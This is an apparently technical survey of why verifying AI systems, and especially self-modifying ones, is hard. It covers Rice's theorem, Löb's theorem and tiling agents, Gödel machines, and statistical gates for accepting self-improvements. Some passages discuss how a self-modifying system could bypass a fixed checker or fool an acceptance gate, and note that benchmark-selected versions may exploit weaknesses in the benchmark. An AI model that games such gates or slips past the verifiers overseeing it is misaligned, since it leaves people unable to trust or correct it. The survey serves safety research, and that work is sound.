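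The proof turns a perfect verifier into a solution of the halting problem:

1. Take any program A and any input i.
2. Write a new program T that first runs A on i, ignores the result, and then opens the valve.
3. Ask the verifier whether T ever opens the valve.

If A stops on i, T then opens the valve, but if A runs forever, T never reaches that step and the valve stays closed. A verifier that was right about every such T would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For another property, T would end with a different behaviour instead of opening the valve.

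*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) applies the theorem to agents. It describes an agent by the action the agent takes after each possible history of inputs and actions, and a standard of behaviour by the set of histories that count as good. If the standard forbids something but always leaves at least one good action, no general procedure can decide which agents always meet the standard.

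Jilk's conclusion is fairly narrow. A person may still prove that one particular agent meets the standard, and this is easy for an agent that never acts. But developers would need a new proof after every change to the code, and if the agent learns, the proof would have to cover every history it might learn from. Jilk instead proposes a "deontological governor", which is another name for a shield. The governor could also cover the agent's successors if each one had to use it, but they would then need the same kinds of inputs and outputs as the original agent.

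### Self-modification as a function on programs

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Every program has a number, and a computable function Φ (phi) takes the number of the current program and returns the number of its successor. The theorem requires that

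- if two programs compute the same function, their successors also compute the same function;
- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one;
- the program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor.

(A similar theorem covers properties that the silent program has, such as "never opens the valve".)

A program is *stable* if it and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. Because of the requirement about equal functions, stability depends only on what a program computes. The silent program is stable, and the safe program with an unsafe successor is not. Rice's theorem therefore applies to stability itself, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it is stable.

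Gumbau Mezquita infers that developers must choose between generality and lasting certification. On this view, no algorithm can use a system's present safety to predict whether its next version will be safe, and a system can receive lasting certification only once it has stopped changing what it computes.

This doesn't follow from the theorem, as the paper's example shows. A program there is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ removes all its answers except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe also knows that the next version won't be. Whether the current program is safe is undecidable, but the inference assumes this is already known.

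The inference does hold for some update rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to input 0, and each update shifts the answers by one, so the new program answers input 0 as the old one answered input 1. A program could answer 0 to input 0 but, on input 1, run an arbitrary program A and answer 0 only once A halts. This program is safe now, but it will be safe after the update only if A halts.

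Other update rules keep changing a system forever but always preserve the property. The one-weight network from the section on certified regions satisfies y ≤ 0.6 for every w from −3 to −1, so one proof covers every version of the network even if training moves w back and forth in that range indefinitely. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem does not apply to restricted update rules, though they sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement. The theorem does not measure this loss, which could be small or ruinous depending on the system.

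The theorem as stated requires that networks computing the same function still compute the same function as each other after an update. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't meet this requirement, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For example, the network y = a·ReLU(b·x) computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 2 and b = 0.5. After one training step on the input 1 with target 0, using squared error and step size 0.1, the first version becomes 0.64·ReLU(x) and the second becomes 0.19·ReLU(x).

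### Who verifies the verifier?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using one AI system to supervise another leads to an endless chain of supervisors. A supervisor that can follow everything a general system might do must be just as general, so nobody can certify that it will remain reliable, and adding another one repeats the problem.

The proof assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself, but a supervisor can be a fixed program. The supervisor also doesn't need to be able to work out the supervised system's behaviour if that system has to supply a proof. The certificate checker described earlier only confirms that the cases are complete and that each weighted sum gives a contradiction, so it can check a proof that it could never have found.

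Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concerns a verifier that checks a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs at each stage. At every stage, the system can behave well on those inputs and badly on others, and the verifier will never detect it. This is a sound argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that analyses the program itself. For example, linear bounds and one split proved y ≤ 0.6 for infinitely many values of x without running the network on any of them.

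Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) describes a regress that doesn't depend on self-modification. A program that checks proofs may contain errors, so something else has to check it, and the chain usually ends with a fallible person. More checking raises the probability that a proof is correct but never makes it certain.

That is true of all mathematics, including Rice's theorem, and Yampolskiy applies the point to the paper's own argument. It limits how much confidence a proof deserves, but it doesn't make the proof harder to find. It is also a good reason to keep checkers small. Yampolskiy cites estimates of 2.3 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines of code. At those rates, a 500-line checker would contain about 1 to 25 bugs, which careful reviewers might find, while a 50,000-line verifier would contain 115 to 2,500.

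### An argument from incompressible data

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses this measure to argue that verification has limits that no amount of computing power can remove.

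Hasan writes a single AI decision as a string x that contains the input, the output and the policy, and P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The theorem is that for any sound proof system and any large enough n, no proof exists of a statement of the form

> P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose a sound formal system could prove that K(x) > 1,000,000 for some string x, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this form, and print its x. The program might need 10,000 bits of code and another 20 to store the number 1,000,000. It would then print x using about 10,020 bits, although the system had proved that this takes more than a million. A sound system can't prove something false, so it has no such proof. Gregory Chaitin used the same reasoning in 1974 to show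 that no such system can prove K(x) > n for any x when n is large enough.

Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant decisions of high complexity, but the theorem only rules out proving both that x complies and that K(x) > n. The obstacle is proving K(x) > n, which a safety verifier doesn't need to do. Suppose the policy requires only that the first bit of x is 0. Half of all strings comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, and most of those strings can hardly be compressed. A verifier can still certify that each one complies by reading its first bit.

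Hasan recommends that each decision come with its own proof. This is sensible, but it would not help if the conclusion were right, because the uncertifiable decisions would have no proof.

### What the theorems leave open

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. Undecidability arises only when one procedure has to answer infinitely many questions. This can happen with a single system. If the system can run any program that a user describes to it, then predicting its response to every possible request is as hard as the halting problem. Whether it ever opens the valve, however, is a single question, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

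A verifier can therefore be sound and always finish if it sometimes answers "unknown". For example, it could approve every program whose code contains no command to open the valve, and answer "unknown" for the rest. It would approve infinitely many programs and no unsafe ones, though it would fail to approve some safe programs, such as T when A runs forever.

Verification tools can be useful even when the general problem is undecidable. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the safety of a control loop is undecidable if its environment follows nonlinear equations, whatever the controller. The tools in this year's control competition still proved properties of many such loops, because a slight overestimate of the reachable set can be enough for a proof.

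Developers can also design a system and its proof together instead of trying to verify an arbitrary program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few components with proved properties can be combined into infinitely many systems that are safe by construction, provided that each combination preserves those properties. Developers can restrict updates in the same way, for example with certified parameter boxes.

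The drawback is that some safe systems and updates remain unavailable. Whether this matters depends on what people expect of the system. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that a system can't be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. "Safe" here means that the system never makes a false claim, "trusted" that people assume it is safe, and "generally intelligent" that it always matches or exceeds human ability. A system that answers "unknown" to even one contrived puzzle that a person can solve therefore doesn't count as generally intelligent, however useful it is otherwise.

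### Which networks are decidable?

Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed feedforward network, in which information passes through each layer once. The theorem's proof uses a program T that can first run any other program, for as long as that takes. A feedforward network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, so it cannot serve as T.

Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a complete verifier may be slow but always finishes. Melo and colleagues give a cruder argument that covers any feedforward network on a real computer. If the input has L bits, a program can try all 2ᴸ inputs. For ACAS Xu, which has five 32-bit inputs, that would take about 10⁴⁸ runs.

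It is less clear whether verification is decidable for networks that use smooth functions and exact real numbers. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that verifying networks with sigmoid or tanh functions is decidable if and only if the theory of real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. Whether that theory is decidable was an open problem at the time. *Verisig* (2018) avoids the problem by allowing a small tolerance in every constraint, which makes verification decidable.

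Loops make a much bigger difference. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies whether a ReLU network with only four neurons per layer, whose output becomes its next input, can ever reach a given set of states. Such networks can simulate any computer program, because the digits of a real number between 0 and 1 can store an unlimited memory.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether any text makes a transformer classifier output "yes". Verification includes this question, since "yes" could stand for a violation. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study the same kind of question for transformers that calculate with a fixed number of digits.

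| System | Decidable? | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, single pass | yes | NP-complete |
| ReLU network in a loop, limited steps | yes | NP-complete or NEXP-complete |
| ReLU network in a loop, unlimited steps | no | – |
| Transformer classifier, limited text length | yes | NP-complete or NEXP-complete |
| Transformer classifier, any length, unlimited precision | no | – |
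| Transformer classifier, any length, fixed precision | yes | NEXP-hard in one formal model, EXPSPACE-complete in another |

In the two rows with limited steps or limited text length, the difficulty depends on how the limit is written in the question. A limit of a million steps takes only seven digits to write but allows a run of a million steps, so the work can be exponential in the length of the question, and the problem is NEXP-complete. If the limit is written as one mark per step, the question is as long as the run, and the problem is NP-complete. NEXP-hard and EXPSPACE-complete problems are provably intractable in the worst case, while NP-complete problems are only widely believed to be.

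Sälzer and colleagues note that their undecidability result doesn't rule out incomplete methods. The result also holds if precision grows slowly with the length of the text, so it doesn't depend on unlimited precision.

Language models that write text before answering are computationally more powerful than classifiers. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove that transformers with standard attention can simulate any program, given a suitable position encoding and no limit on the intermediate steps they write out. Rice's theorem therefore applies to the class of all such models. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) traces such Turing-completeness results back to Pérez and co-workers (2021).

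A deployed model has fixed precision and a limit on the length of its text, so questions about its output are decidable in principle. In practice, even the ten-token prompts are too numerous to check. Melo and colleagues also warn that an agent program that calls the model repeatedly adds an outer loop that may have no limit.

### Do finite machines escape?

Melo and colleagues propose that every AI system be guaranteed to stop. A counter could force it into a final state after a set number of steps, or its reward could include a penalty that grows with time until continuing is never worthwhile. They argue that other properties, including alignment, then become decidable.

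Knowing that a program always stops isn't enough to make its safety decidable. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs A for n steps, and opens the valve if A has stopped by then. This program always stops, but it keeps the valve closed for every n only if A never stops. Deciding whether it is safe is therefore as hard as the halting problem. The question becomes decidable if the input also has a maximum size, as it does in the networks that Melo and colleagues describe.

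Gumbau Mezquita replies with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. A finite structure could be a table of a machine's memory at each step of a run. The proof converts a program into a statement that is true in some finite structure exactly when the program stops, because only a run that ends fits into a finite table. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations, and that self-modification might lead to any of them.

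Trakhtenbrot's theorem has no bearing on a single finite machine, as Gumbau Mezquita accepts, because a program can examine any one finite structure exhaustively. Self-modification doesn't change that if the amount of memory is fixed. The system's code is stored in that memory, so rewriting the code is a change of state. A machine with N bits of memory has 2ᴺ states, which include every future version of the program. The theorem becomes relevant if the system can keep adding memory without limit, or if someone wants one procedure for machines of every size. Even then, particular statements can have proofs that cover every size. For example, the theorem about the shielded car holds for learners of any size.

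The amount of computation required is a better objection to the reply by Melo and colleagues. A gigabyte of memory has 8 billion bits, so the number of its possible states has about 2.4 billion digits. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and want the limits to apply over a tractable time frame, such as 2⁸⁰ steps, not 2 to the power of 1,000,000. For longer runs, decidability has no practical use unless someone finds a proof that avoids listing the states.

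### Does every true safety property have a proof?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew the opposite conclusion in a forum debate under the post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He wrote that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, "there is a formal proof of any safety property which actually holds".

The completeness theorem guarantees a proof from a set of axioms for any statement that is true in every *model* of those axioms, meaning every structure in which they hold. But a safety property only has to be true of one system, and the axioms that describe the system may have other models in which the property is false.

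The axioms of arithmetic, for example, hold for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also in non-standard models, which contain extra elements larger than all of these. Suppose a program C searches for a contradiction in these axioms and opens the valve if it finds one. The axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so C searches forever and the valve stays closed. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove C safe. In some non-standard models, C does find a contradiction, but at a "step" that comes after every ordinary number of steps, so the real program never reaches it.

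Stronger axioms could prove C safe, but a similar program would exist for them too. More generally, Rice's theorem implies that no sound proof system can prove the safety of every program that never opens the valve. If one could, a verifier could search for a proof while also running the program on more and more inputs, looking for a violation. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the verifier could decide safety for every program, which the theorem rules out.

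Omohundro's claim is right for systems that the axioms describe completely. For a finite machine, the axioms can list every state and transition, so every model of the axioms gives the machine the same behavior. The claim also holds for fixed ReLU networks, because every true property of the kind considered here has a certificate made of cases and multipliers.

However, the completeness theorem puts no useful limit on the length of a proof. Some systems have a feature that makes a short proof possible. In one example from the debate, the total energy of a weight on a spring never changes, which limits how far the weight can ever move, so nobody has to simulate the motion. Another participant doubted that complex systems built from neural networks have such simplifications. Omohundro argued, more practically, that complex systems are unlikely to be safe by accident, so designers should build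 them with formal models from the start.

Another proposal is that infrastructure should refuse an AI system's requests unless the system proves that they obey the rules. This is compatible with all the theorems above, since the infrastructure only has to check proofs. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the system then can't carry out safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty if the request is to replace the system with a new version and the system has to judge the proof itself.

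## Can a system prove that its own next version is safe?

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that evaluates rewrites, without outside approval, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The design shows what a self-verifying system would need and where the idea has problems.

### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs from six groups of axioms, which describe:

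- the hardware: how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- rewards: what each input is worth and what each computation costs;
- the environment: how the surroundings may respond to the machine's outputs;
- general mathematics, including probability;
- the initial state: the contents of memory at the start, including the machine's own code;
- utility: the quantity to maximise, such as expected reward over the remaining lifetime.

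Because the axioms cover the machine's code and hardware, its proofs can be about the machine itself. The searcher runs many small proof-writing programs and gives more time to those it rates as more probable at the outset. These programs can only add axioms and valid inferences, so they can't produce an invalid proof. The search succeeds when it reaches a *target theorem*:

> utility of switching to the new code at time t > utility of keeping the present code

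A short routine then checks that time t hasn't passed and hands control to the new code, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that any such switch is better than waiting for the search to find a different rewrite. This is because the present code would go on searching, so the utility of keeping it already includes any better rewrite it might find later. The new code need not be the best possible program. The theorem concerns utility, so safety counts only as far as the utility function includes it.

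The theorem explicitly assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. If they overstate how well a car's brakes work, as in the shield example, they are still consistent, but the machine might prove that it should start braking when it is already too late to stop. Wrong hardware axioms are just as dangerous, because a memory fault can alter the code after the proof is complete. Schmidhuber suggests describing error-prone hardware with probabilities, but those probabilities also have to be correct.

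The other difficulty is finding the proofs. The search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest proof-writing program would, but that factor can be enormous. If the program has 20 instructions, each from a set of ten, the factor is about 10²⁰. The machine could replace its searcher with a better one, but the old one must first find a proof that justifies the replacement.

Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that is easy to prove useful is one that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites they justify are improvements. To rely on that, the machine would have to prove that every statement about rewrites it can prove from its own axioms is true, and a theorem from 1955 severely limits such proofs.

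### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Martin Löb's theorem states, for any sentence φ:

> If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts this in terms of trust: a proof system can't trust itself except when it already knows the answer. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

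1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "φ is false" to the axioms. The enlarged theory proves "T does not prove φ".
3. If T doesn't prove φ, then adding "φ is false" causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory can follow this argument too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. Only an inconsistent theory can do that. "φ is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

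Suppose T could prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ. Then it could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't guarantee its own reliability in general, though this is no reason to doubt any particular proof in T.

### Approving an equally capable successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff apply this to programs that build their own successors. Suppose program A acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering a replacement, B, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same T. By analysing B's code, A can prove

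> B opens the valve only if T proves that opening the valve is safe.

It needs to prove

> B opens the valve only if opening the valve is safe.

The missing step is "if T proves that opening the valve is safe, then opening the valve is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe. A would need a safety proof for every action that B might take in any situation.

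A could look for all those proofs before starting B, but then B could do only what A had already worked out. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust* that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want to avoid this. A useful theory of successors has to allow for successors whose decisions the predecessor can't predict.

Giving each successor a weaker theory works for a limited number of replacements. Let T₁ be T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. Let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten replacements the program uses plain T and has no weaker theory left in the series. Each version can also prove less than the one before, although replacements are meant to improve the system. Starting with a theory that includes every Tₙ only delays the end, because the first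 successor has to use some particular Tₙ, such as T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, which allows only a million more replacements.

### Proposed ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that allow any number of successors whose theories never fall below a fixed strength. In the first, each theory in an endless series implies that the next one's theorems are true, provided that a certain number does not encode a contradiction in standard set theory. T can prove the condition for any particular number but not for all numbers at once, and this gap keeps the series consistent. But the theories also prove that standard set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.

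The second construction uses an unknown number k. If a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its predecessor can conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps, provided k is above zero. Viewed from outside the program, k can be arbitrarily large, but the program itself can't prove that k is above zero. Both constructions show that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out every way for a program to trust its successor's proofs, though neither gives a sensible set of beliefs for a real system.

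Changing the logic is another option. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and proposes two that avoid the problem.

Other researchers replace proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and co-workers introduced *probabilistic reflection*, in which a system can be certain of its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly. Consider the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 50%". If the system could determine the sentence's exact probability, it could also determine whether the sentence was true, and every value from 0 to 1 would then be wrong. If it can determine the probability only approximately, the sentence can have a probability of exactly 50%, because the system can't tell whether the probability is below 50%.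 Christiano and co-workers proved that a consistent assignment of probabilities with this property exists. They did not provide a practical way to compute it, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff noted that nobody had yet designed an agent that used it.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a logical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and its price changes daily as a theorem prover produces results. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that a computable algorithm can meet this standard.

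A form of self-trust follows. Suppose the reasoner assigned φ only 70% on the assumption that its later probability would exceed 90%. If it kept making this kind of mistake, a trader could keep profiting by buying early and selling late. So in the long run, the reasoner must assign φ at least 90% on that assumption. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the reasoner never concludes that whatever it comes to believe is true.

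The guarantee holds only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long mistakes can continue. It also concerns the same algorithm at a later time, not a redesigned successor. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full account, describes this kind of self-trust as subtle enough to need its own paper.

Demski and colleagues study when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no incentive to modify itself. In their simplest theorem, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, in a world that rewards only outward behaviour, and every plan that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it. For agents that decide one step at a time, their first theorem has to assume that the separate decisions already fit together well, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They describe all these results as sketches. The theorems concern stability rather than safety,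 so an agent with a harmful goal could also satisfy them.

### Keeping the verifier fixed

The obstacle arises when a successor may act on any proof in T, and it disappears if the rule for accepting updates is narrow enough. Suppose a system may change only its network's parameters, and only when a fixed checker accepts the kind of certificate described earlier, made of cases and multipliers. Ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove that the checker never accepts a certificate for a false property. The system can therefore prove in advance that every later version will meet its specification, as long as no update can alter or bypass the checker.

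*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a similar restriction, in which a successor could be allowed to prove theorems but not to act. For a self-modifying machine, this might mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

An outside verifier with a stronger theory can handle even the general case. Suppose it uses T₁, whose extra axioms state that whatever T proves is true. It can then argue about the whole chain of successors at once:

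1. No program in the chain acts without a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action that any of them takes is safe.

Proof strength doesn't decline from one version to the next, because the verifier is never replaced by a weaker one. The verifier can't prove that T₁ is reliable, so people have to accept T₁ on other grounds, which is a small step for anyone already willing to act on proofs in T. Both T and T₁ depend on correct axioms about the hardware and the environment, and the verifier has to stay outside the part of the system that rewrites itself.

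### From proofs to test scores

A fixed verifier still needs a proof to check, and proving improvement is infeasible for most updates to large networks. Developers usually rely on test scores instead. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and co-workers introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of versions, and uses benchmark results to decide which versions to develop further. Its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Despite its name, it proves nothing about its rewrites, so a version can be selected because it was lucky or exploited a weakness in the benchmark.

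*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept every true improvement and reject every other update. Much as with the halting problem, someone can write a candidate update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Like Rice's theorem, the result still allows a gate that never accepts a bad update but rejects some good ones.

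If the tests have a time limit and the list of candidates is finite, a program can try every candidate. The guarantee then covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues prove that a chain of updates can raise such a score at every step while the true score falls. For example, if a coding agent's tests stop after one minute, each update could let the agent solve one more quick task but two fewer slow ones.

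### An error budget for all updates

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a paper they have since revised, replace the proof of improvement with a statistical test. The procedure is:

1. Generate candidates and compare them on development data, as often as necessary.
2. Choose one candidate and freeze it, along with the current version, the score and the test.
3. Reserve part of a total error budget for this attempt.
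4. Run both versions on new confirmation data, and accept the candidate only if it passes the test at the reserved error level.
5. Count the reserved part as spent, even if the candidate fails, and continue from whichever version is in use.

Data used to develop a new version can't also be used to confirm it, just as certifying a parameter box requires a sample that wasn't used to find the box. The code that runs the test, holds the data and tracks the budget also has to stay out of the system's reach, like the fixed verifier above.

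If the test at attempt t wrongly accepts a non-improving candidate with probability at most αₜ, and the αₜ add up to no more than the total error budget α, then the probability of *ever* accepting such a candidate is at most α. This follows because the probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the individual error probabilities. So with probability at least 1 − α, the true score never falls, provided its definition stays the same.

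One possible schedule is

> αₜ = 6α/(π²t²)

which works for an unlimited number of attempts because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Suppose α is 0.05 and the score lies between 0 and 1, like a success rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples that limits the error in one direction to 0.02 is

> n = ln(1/αₜ) / (2 × 0.02²)

Testing whether one version beats another requires measuring the difference between their scores. If each score lies between 0 and 1, the difference lies between −1 and 1. That range is twice as wide, so the same precision takes four times as many samples.

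| Update | Permitted chance of error | Samples for one score | Samples for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 4,400 | 17,500 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 10,100 | 40,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000030% | 21,600 | 86,500 |

The thousandth update needs only about five times as many samples as the first, although its permitted chance of error is a million times smaller. But each update needs new samples. Testing the first 1,000 updates would take about 19 million samples if each test measures one score, or 77 million if it measures the difference between two scores. That is feasible when a computer can generate and grade the tasks, but not when each sample is a patient or a test flight.

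Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a program for numerical integration that adjusted its own settings. The program considered 40 changes in each of 2,000 runs. With only a quick screening test, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that didn't help. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. Under a stricter accuracy requirement, both methods had the same success rate and accepted no changes that didn't help.

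The experiments don't show much benefit from sharing one budget across all updates. A simpler rule, which tests each change at the 5% level without limiting the total, also made no errors on the integration program and used slightly fewer resources. In simulations with artificial data, the shared budget reduced the percentage of runs that accepted a bad change from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes that had no effect, and its final scores were lower because it also rejected more of the useful changes.

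Another experiment applied the procedure to an image classifier. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points better than the original on 25,000 confirmation samples, so the system adopted it. The second was 0.4 points better on development data but showed no gain on confirmation data, so the system kept the current version. On separate images, the adopted update raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the rejected candidate would have added only 0.04 points. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computing, compared with four hours for all the training. The short confirmation time is encouraging, but two decisions can't show whether a 5% error limit holds over many updates.

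### Tolerating some bad updates

It is difficult to guarantee that no bad update is ever accepted. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead presents a method, TRUST, that limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptable, meaning that they lower the true score by at least a chosen margin ε. The main theorem is that this expected share is at most a limit q.

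This allows less strict tests as the system improves, because one bad update among ten accepted ones is a smaller share than one among two. With q = 0.3 and 30 rounds, an equal division of the budget permits a 1% chance of error in the first test and a 5% chance after four acceptances. A language model can shift more of the budget to candidates it considers promising, and the theorem holds even if the model's judgement is poor.

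TRUST also reuses its validation data, which saves samples but tends to make later candidates look better than they are. The theorem assumes that this bias stays below a limit that the user sets. In the main experiments, the limit corresponds to 2 percentage points. Gao and colleagues don't offer a way to find the right value from data.

They tested TRUST on language-model agents that revised their own prompts, memory and workflow while the underlying model stayed fixed. They used two models and three benchmarks, which covered reading questions and programming. Each of the six combinations of model and benchmark had five runs of 30 rounds, with 200 validation examples and 300 separate test examples. The table averages the results over the six combinations. The PACE method tests each update separately, without a shared budget.

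| Rule for accepting updates | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates that did not improve the score | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher validation score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Wu and colleagues' budget, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Wu and colleagues' budget, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Almost half of the updates accepted on score alone brought no improvement. The agents that accepted them finished only about a point behind TRUST on average, and ahead of it in two of the six combinations. But their scores were much less steady, with the largest fall during a run averaging 5.0 points, compared with 0.05 for TRUST.

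Wu and colleagues' method accepted only three updates across all the runs, but it needs far more than 200 examples. With the schedule above, a Hoeffding test on 200 examples would require a measured gain of 19 points to accept the first update and 28 to accept the tenth.

TRUST did much better in these tests than its theorem guarantees. The experiments used q = 0.3 and a margin of 10 percentage points, so the theorem allows an expected 30% of accepted updates to lower the score by 10 points or more. It also does not limit the size of any single loss. That guarantee may be enough for a question-answering agent that can return to an earlier version, but not for an aircraft controller.

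### What a certificate of improvement leaves out

Statistical certificates of this kind concern an average score on a chosen measure. Wu and colleagues certify that the new version has a higher average than the old one, and TRUST certifies a limit on the share of accepted updates that cause large losses. As with the averages in studies of forgetting, neither claim implies that the network meets a specification for every input.

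Such tests can easily miss rare failures. If a new version fails catastrophically on one input in 100,000, the 21,600 samples used to test the thousandth update would miss the problem about 81% of the time. Even if no sample fails, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 7,200. A system that handles a million inputs a day could therefore still fail more than 100 times a day.

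Reusing test data can make useless updates look good. If 100 candidates all have a true success rate of 50% and make their errors independently, the best will typically score about 59% on the same 200 test examples. New confirmation samples avoid this problem, but a developer who runs out of them has to collect more or, as TRUST does, rely on an assumption about bias.

A certificate also applies only to the distribution of inputs that the confirmation data represent. If a delivery robot's new version is better on dry roads but worse on ice, summer tests will favour it. The certificate will remain correct for summer conditions, but the older version would be safer in January.

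## What cannot be checked when the environment changes?

Nothing in the delivery robot's summer certificate can signal that the roads have turned icy. A changing environment can defeat a correct proof in five ways:

- the inputs leave the verified set;
- the environment model is wrong;
- the requirement that matters has no formula;
- the system's own actions alter its data;
- the specification goes out of date.

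A system can detect some of these failures within milliseconds but cannot detect others at all. Until a failure is detected, only a safety margin protects the people nearby.

### Inputs outside the verified set

The third ACAS Xu property covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. A program can check whether an encounter is within the property's bounds with a few comparisons, before anything uses the network's output, but even this may be too late. The two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cross the 300-foot range in about 0.15 seconds, and a system that checks once a second could miss it altogether. The system therefore has to start its fallback early, by a distance equal to the closing speed times the delay. If it takes one second to notice and react, that distance is at least 1,940 feet.

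Images have no such simple test. Robustness proofs cover tiny regions around particular pictures, so a check that accepted only images inside those regions would reject practically every new photograph. Developers instead use programs to detect unfamiliar images, but these are usually learned or statistical and can miss some.

Another remedy is to enlarge the verified set so that it includes realistic changes. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, train a second network G to produce altered versions of an image, for example with fog or slanted handwriting. The set to verify for an image x is

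> S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

Here z is a list of numbers that controls the alteration, μ(x) and σ(x) are the typical value and spread of z for this image, and δ limits how far z may be from μ(x). Connecting G to the front of the classifier gives one larger network, and a verifier can check whether every permitted z leads to the right label.

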